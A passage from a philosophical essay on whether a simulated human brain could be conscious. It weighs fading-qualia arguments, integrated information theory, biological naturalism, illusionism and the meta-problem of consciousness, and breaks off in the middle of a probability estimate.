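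### From chips to a program

Even if the chips work, Robot is very different from Ruth. Robot has a real body and a separate chip for every neuron. Ruth's neurons are numbers in a computer's memory, and a processor updates them in turn. Aides notes in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that Chalmers uses his thought experiments to support the general claim that the right kind of computation has a mind. Getting from Robot to that claim requires taking away the body and the separate chips.

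Taking away the body is fairly easy, because engineers could give Robot the signals that a body at a basketball game would send, and use Robot's outgoing signals to move a simulated body. Nadia's living brain is already in this situation.

To take away the separate chips, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job. One person then takes over a second neuron, keeping a written record of the state of each, then a third, and so on, until a single person is doing everything with an enormous pile of records. This is almost the same as the clerk who computes Simone in pencil. Chalmers thinks the system would still have experiences as long as the marks on paper preserved the brain's causal organisation, though the person doing the work wouldn't have them. Replacing the person with a processor and the paper with computer memory gives an ordinary computer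 running a program.

Joe's reports stay the same throughout, but the fading argument also requires him to go on believing that the colours are vivid. This is because the argument relies on it being implausible that a clear-headed person could be wrong about his own experiences. Chalmers can say that the belief remains because the organisation does. If doubling up destroys the organisation, an opponent can say that Joe's beliefs fade together with his experiences and only his words are left. Joe would then not be mistaken about his experiences, so the argument would no longer work.

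So the argument applies to Ruth only if her program keeps the organisation of a brain. In a brain, two neurons, A and B, might send signals to each other. In Robot, A's chip acts on B's chip through a wire. In the computer, the processor reads the numbers for A and B, calculates their next values and stores them. If an engineer changes A's number, B's next number changes as it would in the brain, which suggests that the program keeps the brain's organisation.

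This is true only if one looks at the memory after each complete round of updates. Halfway through a round, A's number is new and B's is old, and a brain is never in a state like that. The same processor also changes every number, whereas each neuron changes through its own machinery. Beisbart thinks such differences make the computer too unlike a brain, and according to some theories of consciousness, the hardware determines whether a system is conscious. A computationalist can answer that only the way the numbers depend on one another matters. The fading argument can't settle this dispute, because it compares systems that already have the same organisation, and the two sides disagree about whether a brain and a computer running Ruth have the same organisation.

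### Spark plugs that nobody hears from

dfranke's spark-plug machine separates the program from the parts that are supposed to feel. dfranke suspects that real spark plugs are too crude to feel anything, and offers the design only on Bostrom's assumption that no detail finer than the firing of synapses matters for experience. If that assumption holds, dfranke says, the array of plugs would have human-like qualia and the computer alone wouldn't.

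The cable carries signals only from the computer to the plugs. Suppose the program simulates a philosopher writing an essay about the taste of lemons, and somebody unplugs the cable halfway through. The sparks stop, but she writes the same second half she would have written with the plugs connected, because every word depends only on the program. A reader commenting on *We are not living in a simulation* objected that this makes qualia epiphenomenal, meaning that they have causes but no effects. If the taste of lemon doesn't affect what anybody writes about it, the essay could describe the taste correctly only by an extraordinary coincidence.

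dfranke replied that an effect can be predicted without being produced. You don't have to let go of a ball to know that it will fall. In the same way, the simulator can work out what a spark, and the feeling that comes with it, would have done inside a brain, and then continue as though it had happened.

This answers the point about coincidence. If the taste of lemon causes a person to write about it, and the program accurately copies that person's brain, its essay will be right about the taste even if the program tastes nothing. A thing can also have effects when something else could replace it. A mechanical pump can do the work of a heart, but the muscle in a healthy heart still moves the blood. Similarly, feeling might be part of how living neurons do their work, even if chips could do the same work without it. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on the brain's material can use this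 defence.

Even if the qualia in a brain have many effects, any qualia in the array of spark plugs have none. When a synapse fires in a brain, it affects whether the next neuron fires, but a plug in the array sparks only because the computer triggers it, and would do so whatever the plugs around it did. If the array does taste lemon, this has nothing to do with why the philosopher writes "I taste lemon." Like Olympia's arm, the array goes through a series of states that something else worked out. One simulated firing leads to the next only in the program, which according to dfranke doesn't have the philosopher's feelings.

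An engineer could put a sensor next to each plug and make the program wait for the sensor's reading before it continues. Unplugging the cable would then stop the essay. But the program would use only the readings, so a small lamp that produced the same reading would work as well as a spark. The engineer could replace the plugs with lamps one at a time without changing a word of the essay, and anyone who thought that the plugs tasted lemon would have to say whether the taste faded, vanished or stayed.

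## A small circuit and the computer that simulates it

Some theories of consciousness specify which physical facts determine whether a system feels anything, so we can apply them to a computer without asking what its program describes. The most detailed is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues used IIT to compare a very small circuit with a computer that simulates it perfectly in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They concluded that two systems can do exactly the same things without having the same experience. If they are right, a computer could run Ruth's program without a mistake and still not have her pain.

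### What phi measures

IIT starts with experience and works back to matter. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, claim that every possible experience has five properties, and that the physical system behind it must have five matching ones:

| Property | In experience | In the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The parts affect one another, not just things outside |
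| Information | It is this experience and no other | The system is in one state, which picks out a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Cutting the system into parts reduces its causal power |
| Exclusion | It has definite borders | One set of parts counts, and overlapping sets don't |
| Composition | It has a structure, such as a hand attached to a body | Smaller groups of parts have causes and effects of their own |

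Phi (φ) measures integration as the causal power over its own states that a system loses when cut at its weakest point. The set of parts with the highest phi has the experience. A related quantity, capital Φ, adds up the phi values of all the causes and effects within that set. The pattern these causes and effects form is supposed to determine what the experience is like.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose that A always copies B's last state, while B copies A's. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain: A will be off and B will be on. Now cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss decide what B receives. The probability of that next state falls from 1 to 1/2. In a simplified version of the measure that looks only at effects,

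φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the probability of the next state in the intact system, and p_cut is its probability after the least damaging cut. Here φ = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1. Cutting the connection from B to A does the same damage, so the pair has no weak point.

If B copies A but A copies a switch outside the pair, B has no effect on A. Separating them in that direction makes no difference, so φ = 1 × log₂(1 / 1) = 0. Under IIT, the pair is two separate things. For the same reason, φ is zero for any system in which influence runs only one way, however large or capable it is.

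Phi depends on how the parts would respond in every state, not just on what they are doing now, so a connection that carries no signal can affect it. Maudlin objected to computationalism because it allows an experience to end when an idle connection is cut, but IIT allows this too. IIT's supporters therefore need a different argument against computationalism.

### Four gates and 117 gates

The circuit in the study has four logic gates, called P, Q, R and S. The computer that simulates it has 117 gates. It is a stored-program computer, meaning it keeps its program in memory, as ordinary computers do, so the same hardware can simulate many different circuits.

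A circuit of four gates, each either on or off, takes very little information to specify. The gates have 2⁴ = 16 joint states, so a list of each gate's next state after each joint state has 4 × 16 = 64 entries. By changing the entries, a programmer could describe any of 2⁶⁴ circuits, about 18 billion billion, without rewiring anything.

Tononi and two co-authors of the study, Larissa Albantakis and Christof Koch, were also among the authors of *Only what exists can cause*, which summarises the result:

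| | The circuit | The computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| Phi of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
| What has phi above 0 | All four gates together | Separate small parts, such as memory registers and the clock |
| Causal structure | Many causes and effects, bound together | Trivial, and the same whatever the computer simulates |

According to IIT, the circuit is one tiny subject of experience, while the computer is a collection of even simpler subjects unrelated to the circuit. Loading another program changes the contents of the memory but not the causal structure of the registers and the clock. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the result holds whatever the simulated system does.

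The one-way pair helps explain how a machine with 117 gates can have a phi of zero. If any part, such as a clock, sends signals to the rest but receives none, there is no return path, so a cut in that direction loses nothing. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch also noted that each gate in a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. For this reason, they suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many small systems with little integrated information, existing at the very fast pace of its clock.

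Tononi and colleagues say that their conclusion holds for systems of any size, though they exclude quantum computers and hardware built like a brain. The claim about computers is easier to defend than the claim about brains, because one harmless cut is enough to show that phi is zero, while showing that phi is high requires ruling out every harmless cut. Even 117 gates can be divided into two groups in about 8 × 10³⁴ ways, and nobody has calculated phi for a human brain.

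A computationalist could object that the study examines the computer at the wrong level. If we ignore the 117 gates and look only at the four memory cells that stand for P, Q, R and S, once per complete round of updates, the cells depend on one another just as the simulated gates do. IIT allows large units made of smaller parts, but each unit must itself be irreducible. An ordinary computer uses the same circuits to work out the next states of P, Q, R and S, so it is hard to see how each of the four could be a separate irreducible unit. Beisbart doubted for a similar reason that a computer resembles the brain it simulates.

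Kanai and Ma call the study a sharp version of the objection that simulating a brain isn't enough for consciousness. IIT meets their demand to name a structure that the computer lacks, while the bare comparison with a storm doesn't. But the study assumes IIT, so someone who doubts the theory can accept that phi is zero for the computer and deny that this matters.

### Two machines that give the same answers

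If IIT is true, behaviour can't show whether a machine has experiences, and even the order of its internal states may not. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small circuits that count coins. They give the same outputs for the same inputs, and their internal states follow the same overall pattern. But their wiring and causal structures differ, so the theory implies that they don't have the same experience.

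Kanai and Ma's two registers, where x copies y and y compares x with the input, can illustrate a more general problem called the unfolding argument. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, with inputs 1, 1 and 0, register x goes through the values 0, 1, 1, 0. An engineer could "unfold" these three steps into a circuit with eight cells, one for each register at each moment, where signals pass only from earlier cells to later ones. This circuit gives the same answers as the two registers for every input sequence of that length. The registers affect each other, so they have some phi, but the one-way circuit has none.

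In the same way, one could in principle unfold a brain for an hour of conversation, though the result would be enormous. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, discuss one-way systems like this and ask whether a theory with this consequence is testable. Experimenters learn what people experience mainly from what those people say and do. If systems with high phi and systems with none can say and do the same things, it seems no experiment of this kind could show that experience depends on phi.

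Supporters of IIT answer that the theory was never about behaviour. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". On this approach, scientists test IIT on people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and then apply it to machines, whose reports they can't check. This is sensible, and behaviour is an imperfect guide to consciousness even in people. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review of current theories, notes that some patients who show no outward response turn out to be conscious.

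Many computationalists also deny that behaviour is enough. Kanai and Ma point out that nothing in the unfolded circuit plays the role of register y throughout. An experimenter can hold y at 0 in the original by clamping one register, but in the unfolded circuit she has to clamp a series of cells. These computationalists allow that this difference could matter to experience, so the unfolding argument is a problem for them as well as for IIT, if it is a problem at all. Unlike them, IIT also denies that an ordinary computer has the experience when its stored values respond to one another in the right way.

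*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) objects that IIT implies the fading and dancing qualia that Chalmers finds implausible, since it can't explain how a person whose functions stayed the same would notice any change in experience. However, IIT's disagreement with Chalmers may begin later in the series than Searle's does. *The Problem with Phi* reports that Tononi and Koch expect a neuromorphic device, one whose hardware has connections and dynamics like a brain's, to be conscious. If Robot's chips kept the brain's causal structure, Robot could still have a headache. The headache would stop if a single processor took over the work of all the chips, although complaints about it would still come from the loudspeaker.

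### What the experiments have tested

Supporters of IIT have agreed to some demanding tests. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance which results would count against each theory. *The Mirror and the Map*, an essay on theories of consciousness, describes one with 256 participants that the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025. The study compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, according to which people become conscious of something when information about it spreads across a network that includes the front of the brain.

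IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as a person saw an image. The experimenters found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchrony. The workspace theory did no better, because the burst of activity it predicted when the image disappeared was largely missing. These results count against IIT's account of human vision, though its supporters can blame the assumptions that connect phi with synchrony. More than a hundred researchers had already signed an open letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience, arguing that experiments had tested only peripheral parts of it. That complaint still applies after the later experiments, because nobody measured phi in them.

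Some evidence favours the general idea that consciousness requires integration. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is complex and widespread in people who are awake or dreaming, and much simpler in dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics. But a computationalist would also expect this result, because a brain that can't pass complex signals around can't compute much.

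An experiment to distinguish the two theories would have to change phi without changing the computation. Experimenters could make silent neurons in a person's visual cortex unable to fire. IIT implies that this might change what the person sees. But if the rest of her brain carried on exactly as before, she would describe what she saw in the same way, so her description wouldn't show which theory was right.

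### Staying alive

Seth, a biological naturalist who ties consciousness to life, disagrees with both computationalism and IIT. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains that biological naturalists require a living substrate, whereas IIT's requirement is neither computational nor distinctively biological. A silicon device with enough integration could satisfy IIT, but it would have to be very unlike today's computers to satisfy a biological naturalist.

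One reason for the view is that the division between software and hardware doesn't fit brains. A programmer can move Ruth to a new computer and run the same program. According to *Only what is alive can be conscious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, we can't separate what a brain does from what it is in this way. Even a single neuron repairs itself and produces the materials it needs to survive. Its signals depend on this upkeep and also affect it, so the brain's program may not be separable from its upkeep.

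Seth also thinks emotions and the basic sense of being a self are rooted in the brain's task of regulating the body, which includes keeping temperature and blood chemistry within narrow limits. Ruth's program may simulate this regulation in detail, but the computer running it is not working to stay alive. If her simulated heart stops, the numbers for oxygen in her neurons fall and the neurons die, but the transistors that store those numbers get as much electricity as before.

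This is a real difference between the computer and a brain, but it is harder to establish whether it matters to experience. The brain mixes computation with self-maintenance, but that doesn't show that pain needs both. A bird's wing is also living tissue that repairs itself, and aeroplanes fly without repairing themselves. Seth's supporters can answer that feeling may be more like digestion than flight, but they need evidence for that.

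Such evidence might come from showing that people's feelings follow their metabolism more closely than they follow the brain's processing of information. Links between mood and the heart, gut or immune system would fit this, but they would also fit the view that the brain feels whatever it computes about the body. Stronger evidence would be a change in metabolism that altered people's experience without altering any signal in the brain. But people couldn't report such a change, because reporting it would require a change in the brain's signals.

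### Milliseconds and waves

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) objects to Chalmers's assumption that a computer could simulate a brain perfectly. If one event in the simulated brain takes a millisecond longer than in the original, he thinks there is no good answer to whether the simulation is still perfect, because functional similarity between systems is a matter of degree. He also thinks an experience that lasts a millisecond longer is a different experience, even if nobody can notice the difference.

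Timing matters to him because of a picture of the brain he takes from the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen. Neurons send spikes to particular other neurons, and Shiu's fly model calculates this activity. But charged atoms also move back and forth across the membranes of many cells in rhythm, without setting off spikes. These movements add up to large-scale electrical waves that electrodes on the scalp can detect. The waves make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes also affect the waves.

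The same neuron can contribute to different patterns depending on when it fires. In a wave with 40 cycles per second, for example, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. A spike that comes 12.5 milliseconds after a peak falls in a trough, and may belong with the activity of a different group of cells.

A programmer could add the waves to Ruth's program by dividing her brain into a grid and storing a voltage for each point. Godfrey-Smith anticipates this and says the program would only represent the waves. A wave in a brain is a physical process that spans many cells at once, while in the computer it is a set of numbers at different memory addresses, which a processor changes very quickly. He thinks experience requires a real version of the process, with the right relations between its parts, and "not just some relations that map to the neural ones."

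A computationalist will ask what the physical wave adds if the numbers influence the simulated spikes in the same way that the wave influences real ones. Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim to have proved that the wave adds anything. He calls his picture of the brain "the bet I would make", and he puts no weight on the argument that the burden of proof lies with people who say biological details don't matter. Aaronson places the burden on people who suspect that the hardware matters, but neither side has shown that its view should be accepted by default.

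Godfrey-Smith also uses the point about timing against the replacement argument. He argues that each new chip would alter behaviour slightly, perhaps by moving a hand a millimetre further, so the person's behaviour wouldn't stay exactly the same as chips replaced the neurons. This is probably true, but a small difference in behaviour doesn't explain how someone could lose nearly all his experience and still sincerely describe it as vivid. Other people will notice if the differences add up to something large, and if they don't, Chalmers can restate his argument for people who behave almost identically.

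In *Simulation Scenarios*, a reply to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith (2024) gives a probability of 10% that conscious, humanlike simulated people are possible, compared with Chalmers's 50% or a little more. An experiment would support his doubts if it disturbed the waves without changing the overall rate of spikes, and people then saw or felt something different. That would show that the waves play an important role in brains, but not that a computer has to contain real waves, because a program that calculated them would predict the same reports.

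### If the chips feel something

Panpsychists who reject computationalism don't need to deny that computers have experiences. They can say that the experiences belong to the hardware and have little to do with the program. One argument for this relies on simplicity:

1. A complete theory of consciousness needs a single rule that gives the experience of any physical system, whether it is a brain or a computer.
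2. To find Ruth's pain in a computer, the rule would have to get from electric fields to voltages, from voltages to bits, from bits to the program's variables, and from those to pain.
3. A rule that went straight from the fields to the experience would be simpler.
4. Other things being equal, the simpler rule is more likely to be true.
5. So if a computer has experiences, they probably depend on its fields and not on what it simulates.

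The argument conflates the length of a rule with the work needed to apply it. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but using it to predict the tides in a harbour takes many pages. A computationalist could have an equally short rule, that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. But the rule would also have to determine which groups of physical states count as parts of the organisation, and there is no agreed way to do that. The rival rule is also incomplete, because nobody knows how to get from a pattern in a field to the taste of a lemon.

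If experience depends on the fields, Ruth's words are a very poor guide to it. Engineers design digital chips to ignore small physical differences. If any voltage above 0.5 volts counts as 1, then 0.9 volts and 1.0 volts have the same effect on the next step, so any resulting difference in experience can't influence what the loudspeaker plays. But in a brain, electric fields can influence when neurons fire, so what people say about their experience could depend partly on the fields.

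The chips might also feel much the same when they simulated Ruth's stubbed toe as when they calculated the office payroll. They might feel something even while the simulated Ruth was in dreamless sleep. A person who worried about suffering in the machine would have to study its circuits, and perhaps redesign them, because protecting the simulated Ruth from injury might make no difference.

Researchers could look for evidence in brains first. The colours people see have a structure, in which orange lies between red and yellow and some colours are opposites. If researchers found the same structure in the brain's electric field but not in the pattern of spikes, that would favour the theory. They could then look for such structures in a chip, but they would have no trustworthy report to compare them with.

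McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, thinks that defenders and opponents of conscious machines both overestimate what the scientific evidence shows, and that only agnosticism is justified. The experiments give him good grounds for this. Human brains are alive, highly interconnected, full of electrical waves and constantly processing information, all at once, so evidence that a person is conscious fits all of these theories. But an ordinary computer running Ruth's program has only some of these features.

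### Which machine is Ruth running on?

A program could calculate phi for Ruth's simulated brain and get an enormous number. Someone who accepts the label argument might call this her real phi, because it is the phi of the brain in her world, and say that using the computer's phi instead is a prejudice in favour of our world. Tononi and Koch reject this and call the simulated value virtual. Phi is supposed to measure what physical parts do to one another, and the only physical parts here are in the computer. Calculating the number does not integrate the chips, just as storing a figure for the force between two simulated planets does not exert that force on real objects.

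Seth and Godfrey-Smith can give the same answer about metabolism and waves, and panpsychists can give it about fields. In each of these theories, Ruth's pain depends on a fact about the machine that is the same whether we describe it from the office or from her kitchen. If any of them is true, renaming the two worlds can't create or remove the pain. None of them has enough support to refute someone who thinks the program is sufficient for pain, but that person is also making a claim about what the machine has to do.

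Suppose the office runs Ruth's morning on an ordinary computer on Monday, then on hardware wired like a brain on Tuesday. Her kitchen, her toe and every simulated neuron go through the same states on both days. If IIT is right, she might feel the table leg only on Tuesday, though she says "Ow, that hurts" both times.

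## A simulated person who insists that she feels

On Monday, while Ruth is running on the ordinary computer, a voice on her kitchen radio tells her that she is a simulation and asks whether her toe really hurts. "Of course it does," she answers. "I know I am conscious. I'm surer of that than I am of this table." The woman she is modelled on would have said the same, for the same reasons. An engineer with a log of the run can trace the causes of Ruth's answer. The numbers for her mouth muscles changed because the numbers for certain language neurons had changed, and those changed because other simulated neurons were tracking the ones that respond to injury. The engineer can explain what Ruth said without using the word "feeling", and a neuroscientist with a complete record of the living woman's brain could presumably do the same for her.

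Some philosophers conclude that the trace leaves nothing out, and that anyone who reads it and still asks whether the simulated woman really has experiences is confused about what experience is. Others think the living woman knows that stubbing her toe involves more than a chain of causes, so it makes sense to ask whether the same is true for the simulated woman.

### The coffee tasters

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, imagines a machine that tastes wine. Someone pours in a sample, and the machine types a chemical analysis and some remarks about a velvety Pinot. Anyone who is sure that such a machine would enjoy nothing, however accurate it became, believes in qualia of the kind Dennett rejects. Philosophers have traditionally given them four properties:

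- They are ineffable, because nobody can say exactly what red looks like to them.
- They are intrinsic, meaning that they are simple and have no parts to analyse.
- They are private, because no outside test can compare one person's with another's.
- Their owner is directly aware of them, without having to work anything out.

Dennett argues that nothing has these properties. Suppose you wake up and the grass looks red. A surgeon may have crossed the signals from your eyes, or left those alone and altered your memory of how grass used to look. You would be equally astonished either way, so you can't tell by introspection whether your qualia have changed.

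He then describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who used to love their company's coffee and no longer do. Chase says it tastes the same as ever, but his standards have risen. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds and the coffee tastes different. Either could be mistaken. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes ago, he has no good grounds for saying that his company's coffee tastes as it did six years ago.

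Brain research could help, but Dennett thinks only up to a point. Suppose surgeons rewire Chase so that sugar tastes salty, and he gradually adapts until he passes every test. Physiologists find that the change took place where his brain compares today's tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him and his memories have shifted to match. Or perhaps the comparison happens before the taste arises, and sugar tastes sweet again. Dennett says no amount of physiological detail would settle which is true. If Ruth's engineers performed the same operation on her, they could find the exact step at which her program compares the tastes, but they couldn't tell from the log whether a taste came before or after it.

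These cases make it hard to believe that people have special authority about how their experiences compare with earlier ones, but they don't cast much doubt on the claim that the coffee tastes of something to Chase now. Dennett expects people to fall back on "I know how it is with me right now", and asks what the point of saying so is if nothing follows from it. But if Ruth knows how it is with her, it follows that somebody is being hurt. A realist about experience can give up all four traditional properties and still care about that.

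### Symbols that a program can't take apart

In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher gave a computational explanation of why qualia seem to have such properties. The programming language Lisp has a command, gensym, that creates a new symbol. A program can check whether two of these symbols are the same, but for Drescher's purposes it can't find out anything else about them. He suggests that the redness of red is like one of these symbols.

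A robot might store one such symbol when it sees a tomato and another when it sees a lettuce. It could say at once that the two colours differ, but if someone asked what the tomato's colour is like, it could only answer "like *that*". It couldn't describe the symbol, find any parts in it, or compare it with a symbol in another robot. So the robot would believe its colours had all four properties on Dennett's list, even though nothing mysterious was going on.

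Drescher's comparison of feelings to Lisp symbols is a good start at explaining what people say about their feelings, but it needs more detail. Orange looks more like red than like blue, while two Lisp symbols are either the same or different. Ruth also wants her pain to stop, which isn't explained by its being different from other feelings. A programmer could fill these gaps by adding a table of similarities and a link from pain to avoidance. But even a ten-line program can contain symbols that it can compare and can't describe, and hardly anyone thinks such a program sees red. The comparison therefore explains why Ruth finds her pain indescribable without settling whether she feels it.

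Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, compares qualia to numbers in a way that allows qualia to be real. Mathematicians can build the number 3 out of sets in more than one way. In one version, 3 is the set containing 0, 1 and 2, and in another it is the set containing only 2. Arithmetic is the same in both, because all that matters is that something plays the role of 3. Rapaport thinks that a physical implementation of a colour plays the role of red in a mind in a similar way. If so, a pattern of charge in a chip could play the same role in Ruth that a pattern of nerve activity plays in the living woman. That leaves open whether the two would feel the same, since the two versions of 3 also differ in a way that doesn't affect arithmetic (1 is a member of 3 only in the first).

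### What illusionists deny

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, asks what scientists should do about someone who seems to move objects by thought. They could accept that it happens and either revise physics or look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism. Or they could decide that it is a trick and find out how it works. Frankish recommends treating qualia as a trick.

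Frankish accepts that people have pains and see colours, but he denies that these states have the felt qualities that introspection seems to find in them. Ruth's injury sets off signals about the damage, an urge to pull her foot away, distress, and much else. According to Frankish, introspection misses most of this detail and represents the whole bundle as one simple, awful feel. He calls the physical properties that trigger this misrepresentation "quasi-phenomenal".

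Many philosophers prefer a milder view, on which qualia exist but are not private or indescribable. Frankish thinks this view is unstable, because he can't see what is left of qualia without those features, beyond our tendency to judge that we have them. Clark disagrees in *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*. He argues that sensory qualities are real contents of consciousness, and warns against declaring experience unreal before anyone has explained it.

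If Frankish is right, "Does Ruth have qualia?" makes sense, and the answer is no, for Ruth and for everyone else. It is like asking whether there are unicorns in the stable. The philosopher Pete Mandik goes further. According to *Qualifying Qualia*, a blog post that argues against him, he thinks talk of qualia is circular and empty, so realists and illusionists aren't disagreeing about anything. If so, the question about Ruth is confused. People do explain "qualia" by "what it is like", "what it is like" by "experience", and "experience" by "qualia". But dictionaries also define "alive" and "living" by each other, and people learn both words from examples. Realists think people learn "pain" the same way, from their own pains.

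Frankish leaves open whether Ruth has an inner life like ours. He says that even a zombie would have one, because its introspection would work as ours does. So if Ruth's program reproduces the introspective mechanisms of the living woman, she is under the same illusion as we are. In that case, calling pain an illusion gives no reason to care less about Ruth's pain than about anyone else's.

Illusionists still have to explain how the illusion works. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) admits that they can so far offer only vague sketches. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) adds that they should be able to explain why their view strikes people as absurd, which he thinks is not trivial. Other illusions are easier to accept. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but anyone who measures them readily accepts that they are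 equal, even though they still look unequal. Few people can accept that the pain of a toothache is an illusion while it still seems to hurt.

### Two charges of confusion

After publishing the follow-up questions, dfranke sorted the replies into three positions that seemed consistent. One was scepticism about qualia. dfranke found no fault in its logic and could answer only that the evidence for qualia was so immediate that it was hard to see what the sceptics were missing. In the argument that followed, each side accused the other of confusion.

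One commenter accused believers in qualia of a "mind projection fallacy", or mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world. The commenter argued that human brains have ready-made categories for things with minds and things without. A simulated person seems to fit both, so people feel that there must be a deep mystery about how something inanimate could come to life. According to the commenter, they invoke qualia to keep the categories apart, like a philosopher of the past who grants that a woman draws the same conclusions as a man from the same premises, but insists that she isn't *really* reasoning.

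The comparison works for reasoning, because reasoning well just means getting from premises to conclusions in the right way. Whether pain is like that is in dispute. Having an inborn category doesn't show that the category is empty, since people may well have an inborn readiness to notice snakes, which are real. The explanation also concerns how we sort other things. An opponent replied that a readiness to see minds in moving objects had almost nothing to do with what happens when one sucks a lemon or sits on a tack.

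An opposing commenter argued that the confusion lies in believing that a Turing machine creates an inner universe with a life of its own, since the machine returns its results to us, in our universe, and we decide what they mean. The commenter allowed that there is an inner universe if Tegmark is right that all mathematical structures exist, but then it exists because of the mathematics, whether or not anyone runs the machine.

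This is a fair complaint against the label argument, but not against computationalists who locate the pain in the office, where the chips are.

The sceptic about qualia also argued that either qualia affect what the brain does, in which case a simulation without them would behave differently, or they don't, in which case there is no reason to care about them. The reply was that something else can do the same job, a point that also helped to defend dfranke's spark plugs. For example, transistors affect what an electronic computer does, yet engineers can build an optical computer that behaves identically without any.

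### Whether seeming to be in pain is enough

The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks illusionism defeats itself. In 2018 he published an essay against people he calls the Deniers, and exchanged letters about it with Dennett. Strawson argues that if it seems to you that you have qualia, then you have them. A mirage can look like water without being water, because there is more to water than how it looks. But he thinks that seeming to be in agony is itself agony, so you can't be wrong about being in it.

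Dennett answers that he has never denied that consciousness exists, only that it is what Strawson takes it to be. He says people can know something important about a condition because they have it and still not understand its nature, as with cancer. The comparison doesn't help him much. A tumour can grow for years without the patient feeling anything, so its nature doesn't depend on how it seems, but a pain that seems like nothing to anyone is at least much harder to make sense of.

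Frankish gives a better answer by distinguishing two meanings of "seems". It can mean having an experience with a certain feel, so that seeming to be in pain is trivially the same as being in pain. Or it can mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with such a feel. A brain might do that without being in such a state, just as a faulty fuel gauge can show "full" when the tank is empty. Illusionists use the word only in the second way. Strawson can deny that this is all there is to seeming, but he would then be assuming his view of experience, not proving it.

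The same ambiguity matters for Ruth. Someone might argue that it seems to her that her toe hurts, so by Strawson's principle it does hurt. If "seems" refers to what her program represents, nearly everyone can accept the premise, but a realist needn't accept that anything hurts. If it refers to a felt seeming, the conclusion follows, but the premise already assumes that she has experiences, which is what we wanted to find out. Strawson's argument may show that the living woman can't be wrong about her own pain, but it doesn't show that the simulated one has any.

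A related objection is that an illusion needs someone to whom things seem. Frankish replies that this can be the whole person, rather than a little observer inside the head. Once the brain has produced a misleading picture of itself, many unintelligent parts of it react by forming memories, changing plans or producing speech. Errors don't require a conscious victim, since a security camera that reports a shop-window dummy as an intruder is mistaken even if nobody is watching the screen. A realist can accept this and still say that the illusion of pain is different from the camera's mistake, because it hurts. Frankish would reply that this conviction is itself a product of the illusion, so neither can persuade the other by appealing to how a toothache seems.

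### What her answer is evidence of

In 2018, Chalmers gave the name "the meta-problem of consciousness" to the problem of explaining why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain. Realists and illusionists can work on it together, since both accept that people say such things. Before that, a commenter on *eight questions for computationalists* had pointed out that people's claims "I see red" and "I am conscious" must have causes, and asked for a word for whatever explains them.

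Ruth would be an ideal subject for this research. Engineers could disable her introspective mechanisms one at a time and see which of them she needs in order to insist that she is conscious. (If she does feel things, this would be a horrible experiment.) They might end up with a complete explanation of her insistence, and illusionists could then use it in an argument that Chalmers stated in 1996 without accepting:

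1. If causes that have nothing to do with a thing fully explain why people believe in it, that is a reason to reject the belief. People who can explain every UFO report by balloons and aircraft have no reason left to believe in alien visitors.
2. Physical causes fully explain why people believe that they have felt experiences.
3. Felt experiences are not physical, so those causes have nothing to do with them.
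4. So there is reason to reject the belief in felt experiences.

A realist who thinks pain is a physical state can reject the third step, because on that view pain helps cause the living woman to say "it hurts." The realist still has to decide whether the corresponding state of the computer is also pain.

Chalmers can't give that reply. He holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so we don't infer that we have them from anything we say or do. Frankish objects that such acquaintance could make no difference to our thoughts or words. To think about her pain, Ruth has to represent it, and representations can be wrong, so acquaintance couldn't make her beliefs certain. This is a serious problem for Chalmers. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, thinks that illusionists who believe everything is physical also have a problem. He agrees with Frankish that if physicalism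 is true, consciousness must be an illusion, but argues that this leaves our judgements about consciousness with no rational basis and undermines the evidence for our physical picture of the world. The worry about evidence seems less pressing than the one about our judgements, since a scientist can read a thermometer correctly as long as her eyes and brain respond reliably to it.

People in the office have only Ruth's words and what they know about the machine to go on, whatever the living woman knows about her own case. One commenter on dfranke's questions suggested that if uploading a person destroyed the source of consciousness, the upload should notice, and we could just ask it. Another joked, "you're a p-zombie, you would say that." If the program is accurate, Ruth will say that she is conscious whether or not she is.

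Her answer isn't worthless as evidence, though. Suppose someone in the office thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineers copied Ruth's brain properly, and a 50% chance that a proper copy would have experiences. If a botched copy would have none, the chance that Ruth has experiences is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A proper copy would certainly say "I know I am conscious", and let a botched one have a 10% chance of saying it. Once she has said it, the chance that the copy is good rises to

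0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 98%

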